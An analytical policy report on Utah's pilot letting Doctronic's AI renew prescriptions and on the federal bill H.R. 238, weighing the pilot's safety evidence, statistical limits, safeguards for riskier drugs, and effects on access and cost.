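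In its reply the next day, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing said that renewals still require a full assessment by the AI in every phase, including checks for side effects, interactions and continued effectiveness. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and patients would still have to see a physician at regular intervals. When the AI and the reviewing doctor disagree, reviewers also score the risk the disagreement posed. The State invited the board to examine these results and comment on future proposals.

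Its main reason for refusing to suspend the pilot was that a physician was approving every renewal. That was a good answer to any immediate danger but a poor one to the board's broader objection, because the purpose of the pilot is to find out whether doctors can stop approving every renewal.

The State also cited the ban on changing treatment as a safeguard. The ban does prevent the AI from choosing a wrong new dose. But the board objected partly because patients need their doses changed, and an AI that can only renew or escalate will leave a patient on the wrong dose unless it detects the problem.

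In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to support it. The college, which has 163,000 members, argued that a refill request may reveal a worsening condition, a complication from the drug, or the need for a follow-up visit.

Albuterol, an asthma inhaler on Doctronic's formulary, shows how this might happen. Patients use it for quick relief, so someone who asks for a new one early may be losing control of their asthma. A doctor who noticed might prescribe a different drug to prevent attacks. A good AI could detect the problem too, perhaps more reliably than a busy clinic, if it checked how often the patient had refilled the inhaler, but not if it only confirmed that the inhaler still worked.

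The college also doubted that agreement between the AI and its reviewers was enough to prove safety. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. Wrong refusals matter because stopping a drug suddenly can also cause serious harm. The college noted that reviewing physicians had already rejected some renewals the AI approved, or had asked for more information.

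It also warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. This is a problem for the first phase, which the State treats as the safest. A doctor who sees "approve" on the screen before reading the file may agree with the AI more often than one who hasn't seen its recommendation, which would inflate the agreement rate. Having some doctors decide without seeing the AI's answer would help.

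The college urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed them to be safe, with proper physician oversight and reporting of harm, but it did not ask Utah to end the pilot. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published by JAMA Health Forum, is more favourable and counts the early physician review among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards".

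The doctors are right about what a careful renewal involves, but many renewals are done with less care. The Utah Department of Commerce's later *Policy Memorandum* (2026) observes that a covering clinician in an ordinary practice often approves refill requests from a queue with limited review of each patient. An eight-part interview could be an improvement on that, although the clinician can usually open the patient's chart. The memorandum also acknowledges that national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited.

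Whether a renewal is routine also depends on the patient and the drug. A healthy 35-year-old who has taken the same allergy tablet for years hardly needs a doctor to approve another 90 days, but an 80-year-old with failing kidneys who takes a blood thinner does need one. Doctronic's formulary includes both drugs, so the safety of its renewals depends heavily on whether the AI can recognize which patients need a doctor.

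The board has gained some influence since April. It now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the State's AI office and reviews proposals before approval. Nolla worked with the board before launching. The office has said that outside evaluators will vet new proposals. The board's role is still advisory, and the State can approve a pilot over its objections.

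## How safety is measured and what has been found

An AI that renews prescriptions can err by approving a renewal that a careful doctor would have stopped, or by withholding a drug that the patient needs. In Utah's first results from Doctronic's pilot, doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, and found it too cautious in nearly a third of the cases it passed to them. Nobody yet knows how often autonomous prescribing would harm patients, because few people have used the service and doctors have apparently approved every renewal so far.

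### Four measures of safety

The easiest measure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of the AI's decisions that a reviewing physician agrees with. A company can calculate it within days, without waiting to see whether patients get better. But it is based on the assumption that the physician is right, so if the AI and the physician both overlook a patient's kidney disease, the case counts as a success.

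The agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, although one dispute about renewing a blood thinner for a patient who is bleeding is more worrying than ten about whether to ask for another blood-pressure reading. Severity ratings correct this by grading each disagreement on the harm it might have caused, but they still cover only the mistakes that a reviewer notices.

The escalation rate is the share of cases the AI passes to a human clinician. A high rate may mean that the AI is careful or that it is easily confused. The rate doesn't show whether the AI escalates the right patients, because software that picked 28 of every 100 patients at random would have the same rate as software that picked the 28 who most needed a doctor. The STAT opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* argues that AI is much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at passing medical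 exams. If so, the choice of cases to escalate needs its own test.

Patient harm matters most and is the hardest to measure. Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns of, so the number of reported harms is a minimum. For example, a patient who has a stroke after a mistaken renewal may never tell the company, and the hospital may not know that an AI was involved.

The benchmarks in Doctronic's protocol, which the Utah Department of Commerce published with the agreement, also don't measure harm. In the first phase, they are the AI's approval rate, its agreement with physicians, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy without technical problems. Later phases add the share of renewals that patients or pharmacists escalate, then customer satisfaction and speed. The rate at which pharmacists escalate renewals may be the most useful of these for safety, since pharmacists don't work for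 Doctronic and some know the patient.

The company also plans to have a language model check every conversation for errors. That would cover far more cases than doctors could read, although a second model might miss the same things as the first.

### Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care cases

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, which compared its AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or online consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2 percent. The company also reported no clinical hallucinations (invented medical findings or advice). Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged that the AI performed better in 36.1 percent of cases.

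The study had eight authors, including Doctronic's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. In July 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer described it as work by company scientists that had not been independently reviewed. The authors had a financial interest in the results, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

The 99.2 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. The AI and the clinician disagreed on diagnosis in about 95 cases but on treatment in only four, so they agreed on treatment in nearly all the cases where they disagreed about what was wrong. This may be because many urgent-care complaints get the same treatment, such as rest and a painkiller, or because the researchers applied a loose standard for agreement. iatroX's blog post *Doctronic’s “Autonomous AI Doctor” Claims* takes the figure to mean that the two plans were clinically compatible, but not necessarily identical.

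The study also tested urgent care, which is a different task from renewing a prescription. An urgent-care patient usually has a new problem, such as a sore throat, that the clinician has to identify and treat. A renewal depends more on noticing what has changed since an earlier diagnosis, and a good result in urgent care is weak evidence that the AI can do that.

Doctronic's *Evaluation approach*, a page of technical documentation for its business customers, similarly warns that a general result does not prove that a particular product built on its system works correctly. Yet the study helped launch the pilot. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), it convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could safely renew prescriptions and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

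Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician who has questioned the pilot's legal basis, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The first phase, in which a doctor still approves each case, is a reasonable way to collect those data, but the State chose the drugs and the phases before it had any results on renewals.

### Utah's first results

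Utah published a data sheet in May 2026 on the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent, for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work.

When the AI recommended a renewal, the first doctor to review it agreed in 91 percent of cases. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare.

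These percentages have different denominators, so it is easier to follow them through 1,000 imaginary cases:

- The AI recommends renewal in 720 cases. The first doctor agrees in about 655 and asks for more information in about 65.
- The second doctor would renew about 43 of those 65. In the remaining 22, neither doctor approves the renewal on the information available.
- The AI escalates 280 cases. Doctors consider about 193 of these escalations appropriate and about 87 overly cautious.

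On these figures, the first doctor agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of all cases, assuming that doctors judged every escalation. But Fierce Healthcare refers to "clinical escalations", which might leave out cases that the AI escalated for other reasons.

Agreement with the AI rose to 97 percent after second doctors reviewed the disputed cases and accepted some of its decisions. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) describes agreement as "climbing" to 97 percent, which could suggest that the AI improved, but its decisions stayed the same. Because second doctors saw only the disputed cases, their review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also checked the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, they would probably have questioned some of those too.

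For that reason, 91 percent is the better estimate of how often one doctor agrees with the AI's renewals. It is below both Legion Health's pass mark of more than 98 percent and the 95 percent the State expects in pilots of initial prescriptions. The State may define agreement differently in each pilot, but it would be odd to let Doctronic advance with a rate too low for the others.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, in slides prepared for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be important because doctors often differ on close decisions, so software can't be expected to agree with all of them. But the published percentages don't establish it. Second doctors rejected about two-thirds of the first doctors' requests for more information, but that figure covers disputed cases, so it doesn't show how often doctors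 would differ on ordinary ones.

The 72 percent figure probably counts only patients who reached a medical decision, leaving out those who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug not on the list. The AI completed only about a quarter of the requests that Doctronic received from January to September. The two figures cover different periods, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

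#### How much weight the results can bear

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so the May figures are probably based on a few hundred at most. If doctors had reviewed 300 recommended renewals, sampling error alone would mean the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 87 to 94 percent.

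Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They had a professional duty to stop bad ones, and they questioned 9 percent, but their employer needs high agreement between them and the AI to move to the next phase. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might have no reason to suspect one.

The state has started an independent evaluation, and its slides list outside checks of the reported data as an improvement to the pilot. No results from either appear to be public. In October, Yesil was still relying on the May figures.

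Less information is available on severity. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, after about three months Doctronic had used a published scale to rate its disagreements with doctors as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then, but the State had received only two monthly reports. The later slides describe the risks as generally mild. Outside security testers also found weaknesses, and the State responded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

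In its data sheet, the State calls the AI's excess caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says officials are not rushing to reduce it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Some patients would then get their drugs sooner, but the AI might also start approving cases that it now escalates correctly. Doctors would need to review a fresh set of cases after such a change, because the earlier agreement rate would be a poor guide to how the changed system performs.

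### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that Doctronic completes 250 renewals and no patient suffers serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be about 1.2 percent.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the rate of serious harm could plausibly be when none has been observed. If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the probability that *n* renewals in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 divided by *n*, so any higher rate would be hard to reconcile with a clean record.

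If no patient is seriously harmed in 250 cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of serious harm is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2 percent. For 1,250 cases, the total in the first two phases of Doctronic's original plan, the limit is 0.24 percent, or about 1 in 417. To show that serious harm was rarer than 1 in 10,000, a company would need 30,000 cases without any, or about 47,000 if one patient were seriously harmed.

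At the pace of the pilot's first nine months, 30,000 renewals would take more than 37 years. A target as strict as 1 in 10,000 makes sense because a national service might renew a million prescriptions a year. It would then seriously harm 100 people a year at the target rate, and 2,400 at a rate of 0.24 percent.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but Doctronic's are not entirely independent. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. The state now counts prescriptions instead of patients, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer people. Whether one patient has undetected kidney disease might determine whether several renewals are risky or safe.

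Safety results also depend on which patients use Doctronic. People choose whether to use it, and the State acknowledges in its May memorandum that it doesn't know how they differ from other patients. If they are mostly young and healthy, a clean record would be weak evidence that Doctronic is safe for an 80-year-old on a blood thinner.

A first phase without patient harm would reflect the doctors' work as well as the AI's. To judge the AI alone, the State should count the renewals that doctors stopped and estimate how many would have caused harm. The severity ratings are a start, but the State has not published how many cases fell into each category.

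The second phase should be more informative, since the AI will send prescriptions without waiting for a doctor. Under the agreement, doctors read all 1,000 cases afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 percent. If so, doctors would have read 350 cases over the first two phases, and even if they found no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be almost 0.9 percent. In the third phase, with a 10 percent sample, Doctronic would have to complete 300,000 renewals before doctors had read 30,000.

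Pass marks based on agreement have a similar weakness. The Utah Department of Commerce presents the stages of Legion Health's pilot as a way to prove that its AI is safe. Suppose doctors would disagree with the AI 3 percent of the time in the long run, which is too often to meet the first mark. The AI would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing by luck if the test covered 250 cases and allowed up to four disagreements.

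Small trials can reveal frequent problems. If an AI made a serious mistake in 5 percent of cases, doctors reviewing 250 cases would almost certainly see several. The first phase is therefore a sensible test for frequent serious mistakes, but it cannot show that disastrous ones are rare enough to be acceptable.

### What the AI should be compared with

The Utah Medical Licensing Board compares Doctronic's AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, while the company's founders compare it with no renewal at all. They wrote in a blog post, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because patients go without medicine when they can't get a timely renewal.

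Each comparison is right for some patients. A woman with no doctor who has run out of blood-pressure tablets may be much better off if an AI renews her prescription than if she goes without. But a patient who could have seen her usual doctor next week is worse off if the AI misses a problem the doctor would have caught. The pilot's data would be more useful if the company asked each patient what they would have done without the service.

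Human doctors also make mistakes. In *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice*, a 2012 study by Avery and colleagues for Britain's General Medical Council, pharmacists examined the records of 1,777 patients at English practices. They found a prescribing or monitoring error in about 1 in 20 of the 6,048 prescriptions they checked, and a severe error in about 1 in 550. One type of monitoring error, failing to order a blood test that a drug requires, is also one of the main worries about Doctronic.

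This 5 percent error rate is not comparable to the 9 percent of renewals that Utah's reviewers questioned. The English pharmacists looked for errors in full patient records, while Utah's doctors often just wanted more information. English general practice in 2012 is also an imperfect guide to American renewals in 2026.

To show that its severe-error rate is below the comparison rate of 1 in 550, an AI would need about 1,650 reviewed cases without a severe error. Doctronic's first two phases would supply 1,250 reviewed cases under the original agreement. A fair comparison would also require giving reviewers access to the patients' full records so that they could find the same kinds of error.

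### The State's case on patient records

Critics wanted Doctronic to see a patient's electronic health record, which can contain blood tests, new diagnoses and notes from other doctors. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that mainly shows which drugs the patient has received. Utah's AI office addressed the issue in a Utah Department of Commerce memorandum of 6 May 2026, which calls the health record "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data "a fill record".

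The office accepted that a full record can support a safer decision. For example, a patient renewing an antidepressant may not mention a relevant new diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder. A prescription may also still look active even though a hospital stopped the drug last week.

The office's main reply was that many human prescribers don't see these records either. Most hospitals and practices keep electronic records, but their systems often don't exchange them well. Emergency doctors treat people they have never met, and online clinics renew long-term drugs without records from the patient's other doctors. In Utah, a pharmacist may provide an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office concluded that requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary services don't meet.

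The memorandum then concedes much of the critics' case. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, but Doctronic's AI only exchanges messages. Emergency treatment is also often short, whereas the pilot is for long-term disease, where records are most useful because the decision depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed over months. The office therefore called its comparison with emergency departments and pharmacists "not a complete defense".

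The office considered three policies. The strictest would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment with one of its clinicians. The most lenient would change nothing. The office recommended the middle option. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to choose one of those two steps on their first or second visit, but could still renew the drug if they refused. The company would record the reason for each refusal.

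Its argument against the strict rule was partly about access. By one estimate it cites, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many patients might have no record that Doctronic could easily retrieve. However, the strict rule would have stopped only those of these patients who refused the video appointment.

The other argument was that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, including those that require routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the formulary, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease. The memorandum lists kidney tests for patients on metformin and thyroid function tests among its examples of useful laboratory results. Without this argument, the case for letting patients decline both options is much weaker for these drugs.

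The recommendation is easier to defend for an allergy tablet. A strict rule for drugs that need monitoring and a more flexible rule for the rest would fit the evidence better. The office moved partway towards this in the last part of its memorandum.

### Changes for riskier drugs

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about particular drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed that Doctronic document the following safeguards:

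| Drugs | Limits on renewal | Doctor's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Removed from the formulary | Not applicable |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Screening questions before each refill, a first supply of 30 days, and current laboratory results on file | A visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
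| Corticosteroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | No autonomous renewal of short courses with a falling dose | For long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | A basic blood chemistry test on file within 30 days of the first refill | A visit at day 90 |

The screening for the clot-preventing drugs covers signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruising or blood in the urine, and possible symptoms of bleeding in the brain. The AI would also ask about aspirin, ibuprofen-type painkillers and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answered "yes" to any question, the case would go to a doctor. The questions might identify a patient who is already bleeding, while the laboratory results could reveal failing kidneys before the patient notices anything.

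The rule on short steroid courses is sensible because a patient who needs another course usually has a flare-up that somebody should assess. Long-term prednisone is harder to manage because it can raise blood sugar and weaken bones, so a doctor should check the patient regularly, but stopping it suddenly can be dangerous because the body may be making less of its own similar hormones. If a patient missed the day-60 visit, an AI that simply refused the renewal could cause the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. The service would need a way to get that patient to a doctor quickly.

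These safeguards also make the service less autonomous. A patient on apixaban would still need a blood test and regular contact with a doctor, and the AI would mainly handle renewals in between. That seems a better use of the AI than letting it judge for years whether the drug is still safe based only on the patient's answers.

The memorandum sets no such rules for metformin or levothyroxine. The State of Utah's slides list stronger requirements for records and a clearer process for "certain drugs" among the pilot's improvements, but don't identify which proposed safeguards Doctronic has adopted.

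### Trials of AI in medication decisions

Some studies outside Utah have used better methods, although they tested different tasks. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits* (Zeltzer et al., 2025) examined 461 online visits in the United States. The AI and the treating physician made the same recommendations in 57 percent of visits. Expert physicians rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77 percent of visits and the treating physicians' in 67 percent.

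That AI would have looked poor if judged only on agreement. The researchers had experts judge both sets of recommendations so they could find out who was right when the two differed. Utah could do the same with a sample of renewals, preferably without telling the experts which decisions came from the AI. The study has limits. K Health, which makes the AI, funded it, and the researchers included only visits in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation.

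A larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), tested AI as an assistant to clinicians across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, worked with OpenAI on the study. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible errors. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The clinicians still made every decision, so the study supports using AI to check human prescribing more than it supports autonomous prescribing.

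A 2023 randomized trial, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, came closer to letting AI manage a drug. Nayak and colleagues assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to either ordinary care or a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin under a clinician's plan. Patients with the assistant typically reached their best dose in 15 days, while most patients in ordinary care had not reached theirs after eight weeks. The trial measured results in patients rather than agreement with a doctor, but 32 people are far too few to detect rare harms.

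The AI systems in these studies are also older than the best ones available in late 2026, which would probably make better decisions. But even a stronger model can't account for a blood test result it isn't given, so the findings on missing records are likely to stay relevant longer than any particular accuracy score.

None of the three studies tested an AI that renews long-term prescriptions on its own. A good trial would randomly assign patients who request renewals to either the AI or ordinary care, then follow them for several months through pharmacy and hospital records. Researchers could count dangerous renewals, gaps in treatment and hospital admissions in both groups, including among patients who never report a problem to the company. Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026.

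## Whether AI prescribing would widen access and cut costs

Schweikert's public case for H.R. 238 is brief. Combined with the case that Utah's officials and Doctronic make for AI renewals, it amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Many people cannot reach a prescriber in time.
2. They miss medicine as a result, and this harms them.
3. An AI can prescribe safely enough.
4. The law is what stops it from doing so.

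The safety evidence is still too limited to show whether the third premise is true. The other three are each partly true, but the figures supporters quote cover much more than the problem an AI prescriber could solve.

### Who cannot reach a prescriber

In its May memorandum on patient records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) reports that 22.1 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The figure is based on 2023 state data in a scorecard by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health-policy foundation. Utah has roughly 2.5 million adults, so this would be about 550,000 people.

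A federal survey found that 9.7 percent of Americans have no usual place to go for care, while a survey by the health research group KFF found that about 25 percent have no primary care doctor. Much of the gap probably comes from the different definitions, since someone who always uses the same walk-in clinic has a usual place for care but no primary care doctor. KFF also found that nearly half of adults under 30 have no primary care doctor. Many of them take no regular medicine, so they have no prescriptions to renew.

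Because Doctronic's AI only renews prescriptions, all its patients have reached a prescriber at least once. The AI could help people who have since moved, lost their insurance or seen their doctor retire, especially since new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It can't help someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure. H.R. 238 would allow an AI to write that person's first prescription, but Utah has not yet published results on initial prescriptions.

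Demand has been modest. Doctronic received 2,317 requests in nine months. Even if each had come from a different person without a primary care provider, that would be less than half a percent of the people in Utah who lack one. The service is new and many patients have probably never heard of it, so the need may be much larger.

David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, offers another explanation in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). He thinks many patients probably won't know they have run out of refills until the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy may then simply contact their usual doctor. He adds that the service may not work for people without internet access or much skill with technology. Those people will include some of the rural patients Utah hopes to reach.

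Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, calls the moment at the pharmacy counter "a great point for us to just kind of interject" in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The service might reach many more people if pharmacists began referring patients to it.

### How much harm comes from expired prescriptions

Utah's AI office links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable health spending. It cites a 2014 review of adherence and health care costs by Iuga and McGuire, which draws on earlier research, so the data are more than a decade old. The office says only that missed medication is "associated with" these deaths. People who skip their tablets are often poorer or sicker than those who take them, and some would have died anyway.

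A larger problem is that these totals cover every reason for missing medicine. Some patients can't afford the drug. Others stop because of side effects, forget, or decide they feel well enough without it. An AI renewal helps only when the prescription has run out and the patient still wants the drug.

The office does not estimate how much of the harm comes from expired prescriptions, and neither does the Utah Department of Commerce's January press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). In the release, Oskowitz said that easier renewals would "directly impact" more than $100 billion in avoidable costs. The release also states, without a source, that renewals make up roughly 80 percent of "all medication activity". Even if that is right, most renewals may go through without any gap in treatment.

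The possible benefit depends heavily on the missing share. If expired prescriptions caused 5 percent of the harm, they would account for about 6,250 deaths and $5–15 billion a year. At 1 percent, they would account for 1,250 deaths and $1–3 billion. These percentages are only illustrations, and in either case an AI would prevent only part of the harm. Preventing a few hundred deaths a year would still be a very good result, but it would be a small fraction of the total that supporters quote.

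The benefit also depends on the drug. For someone with type 1 diabetes, running out of insulin can be fatal within days, but Doctronic's formulary excludes injectable drugs. A week without a cholesterol tablet usually does little harm. Blood thinners fall between the two, because a gap in treatment can lead to a stroke but a careless renewal can lead to a serious bleed.

### Whether the law is the obstacle

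State law does prevent autonomous prescribing. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the Doctronic trial "would not be legally possible without the sandbox". But Utah removed that obstacle itself, without a change in federal law, and the FDA has not intervened. The pilot did not need H.R. 238 to start, and the lack of such a law does not explain why so few people have used the pilot.

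The bill would matter more to a company that wanted to operate nationally. A large pharmacy chain might refuse to fill an AI's prescriptions while it is unclear whether doing so counts as misbranding. H.R. 238 would settle that question for any AI that met both of the bill's conditions.

Payment may be a bigger obstacle than the definition of a practitioner. In a 2024 interview, Schweikert said that for many providers considering AI services, the focus "turns out to be making it reimbursable" (Graham, 2024, *AI can enhance health care and enable cost savings, lawmaker says*). He was talking about AI and wearable devices in general. The House Ways and Means Committee had just approved his bill on Medicare payment for such products, but his prescribing bill never left committee.

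### Other ways to keep patients supplied

Patients who run out of refills already have several options, and States could expand most of them without H.R. 238.

Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists supply emergency refills, usually only if they have first tried to reach the prescriber. A legal review cited by Utah's AI office found that only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict such refills to declared emergencies. The patient needs no app, and the pharmacist can see what the pharmacy has dispensed before. But the patient still needs a prescriber when the emergency supply runs out.

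Telehealth clinics already renew prescriptions for long-term drugs, and a clinician on a video call can also change a dose, which Doctronic's AI cannot do. Doctronic also connects patients with doctors at any hour in all 50 states. For patients who can already use that service, the AI mainly makes renewals faster and cheaper.

A doctor can prescribe a 90-day supply with three refills, which lasts almost a year. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, so a patient who relied on it would have to return four to twelve times a year. Longer prescriptions are probably the simplest remedy for stable patients on low-risk drugs, but nobody may ask these patients about new symptoms for months, whereas the AI would ask at every renewal.

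**Prescribing by pharmacists and nurses.** Nau argues that pharmacists should have at least as much power to renew prescriptions as an AI that has less information about the patient. He points out that a pharmacist, unlike Doctronic's system, can measure the blood pressure of someone taking lisinopril. Nurse practitioners already prescribe, and a State could give them or pharmacists more authority under its own licensing laws. Staffing limits this option, because a busy pharmacist has little time for interviews and a nurse may have no free appointments.

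An AI's advantage over all of these is that it can interview thousands of patients at once, at any hour. That matters most where clinicians are scarce and the patient has a phone, a stable condition and a bottle from an earlier prescription to photograph.

### What a renewal costs the patient

Doctronic charged $4 per renewal in January, according to Medical Economics. A patient who renewed one drug every 90 days would pay about $16 a year, or about $48 if they renewed every 30 days, plus the price of the drug. An uninsured patient can easily pay more than $100 for one visit to a doctor's office.

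That price keeps some people away from doctors. In a late 2025 survey by Gallup and West Health, a non-profit health group, 32 percent of adults earning less than $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more. The figures appear to cover only people who had recently used AI for health information, so the share among all low earners is probably smaller.

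But many patients don't need a visit to renew a prescription. Their clinic approves the request, often without charging them, and for them $4 is an extra cost.

The fee may also be too low to last. As long as doctors approve every renewal, two minutes of a doctor's time at $120 an hour would use up the whole $4. The service would cost much less to run if doctors reviewed only a sample of renewals, so Doctronic has a strong financial reason to reach the later phases of the pilot. H.R. 238 would not require companies to pass the savings on to patients.

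### Whether public spending would fall

Schweikert told Graham that technology must help "bend the borrowing and debt curve" and that wider use of AI could make government "better, faster, cheaper". His examples included diagnosis and intake forms, but he gave no estimate for AI prescribing.

The day after Rep. David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238, his office cited a savings estimate when announcing another bill. *Schweikert Introduces Legislation to Mandate Medicare Reimbursement for Wearables* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI could save 5 to 10 percent of US health spending, or about $200–360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The estimate comes from *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (2023), by Sahni, Stein and colleagues. Three of its four authors worked at McKinsey, a consulting firm, and the fourth was the Harvard economist David Cutler.

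Their estimate covers AI across the whole health system, including private spending, and is based on uses available in 2023, when no state let AI renew prescriptions. It therefore provides little evidence about H.R. 238. People also hoped electronic health records would save money, but fewer than 5 percent of US hospitals had adopted them by 2008, before federal incentives encouraged their use.

An AI renewal would save public money only if it removed the need for something that Medicare or Medicaid pays for, such as a consultation or a hospital stay. If it only replaced work that a clinic does unpaid, the clinic would save time but the government would spend the same amount. Better adherence also increases spending on drugs immediately, while any savings from avoided strokes or heart attacks come later. That trade-off could well be worthwhile for cheap blood-pressure tablets, but is less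 likely to be for an expensive drug that does the patient little good.

Utah says its pilot is tracking adherence, access and cost as well as safety, and has promised to publish the findings. The results reported so far show how often doctors agreed with the AI. To interpret the cost data, the state will need a comparison group, because people who take the trouble to renew a prescription online are probably better than average at taking their medicine.

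### Commercial incentives

Quick, cheap renewals could keep people on drugs they no longer need. Some patients taking sertraline, for example, could stop with a doctor's help, but if the renewal interview finds no problem, the subject may never come up. So far, however, Doctronic's AI has tended to be too cautious.

Doctronic's incentives could change that. On the terms reported in January, the company earns $4 when the AI clears a request but may have to provide a free video visit when it escalates one, so escalating more often would lose the company money. Doctronic also has reason to be careful, since a serious injury could end the pilot, but rare harms are easy to miss in a small trial, whereas the fees come in daily.

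Doctors' incentives are imperfect too, because a clinic paid per visit may insist on an appointment that a stable patient doesn't need. For AI services, a flat fee for the assessment, whatever its outcome, and no extra charge to the company for escalating a case would be a partial remedy. States could require this by law, since H.R. 238 has no rules on how companies charge.

Sponsorship by drug companies would be a more serious problem. An AI that chooses a first treatment could steer thousands of patients towards a sponsor's product, while one that only renews prescriptions has little chance to favour a brand because it must continue the drug the patient already takes. In a survey described in Wolters Kluwer's *Defining AI's role in the care setting remains a key challenge*, 70 percent of patients were uncomfortable with how drug-company sponsorship might affect clinical decisions. Wolters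 Kluwer sells clinical reference tools, so it benefits from distrust of competitors that rely on advertising, but the worry is reasonable.

### Losing contact with a doctor

Nau is also concerned that a patient's usual doctor would not know Doctronic had renewed a prescription unless the doctor checked. The doctor might have let the prescription run out on purpose, to bring the patient in for a blood test.

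Patients who have no doctor don't lose contact with one by using the service. Doctronic also limits how many times a patient can renew a prescription before seeing a clinician. But the State doesn't know how many of the pilot's users already have a doctor, and those who do could use the service to avoid check-ups. Automatically notifying a patient's usual doctor of each renewal would solve much of this problem at little cost.

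### Public Citizen's criticism

The consumer group Public Citizen wants Utah to suspend AI renewals while it reviews their legality, safety and accountability. Steinbrook, who directs the group's health research, argues in his July 2026 column that AI should not refill prescriptions autonomously because it is software, not a licensed professional. He thinks Doctronic misleads consumers by using the term "AI doctor". He also wants state medical boards, rather than commerce departments, to decide when AI may be used in patient care.

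The complaint about the name is convincing. Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, but the company's chatbot also invites them to talk to it as they would to their regular doctor. Doctronic could drop that language without losing anything useful.

The argument from licensing is weaker, because whether software should have a doctor's powers is the question in dispute, and its lack of a licence does not show that patients would do worse with it. Steinbrook makes a stronger point when he cites the lack of robust evidence of safety and effectiveness. But he does not weigh the harm to patients who run out of medicine, which Utah's AI office rightly says any safety analysis must include. The refills were also not autonomous in practice when he wrote, because doctors were still approving each one.

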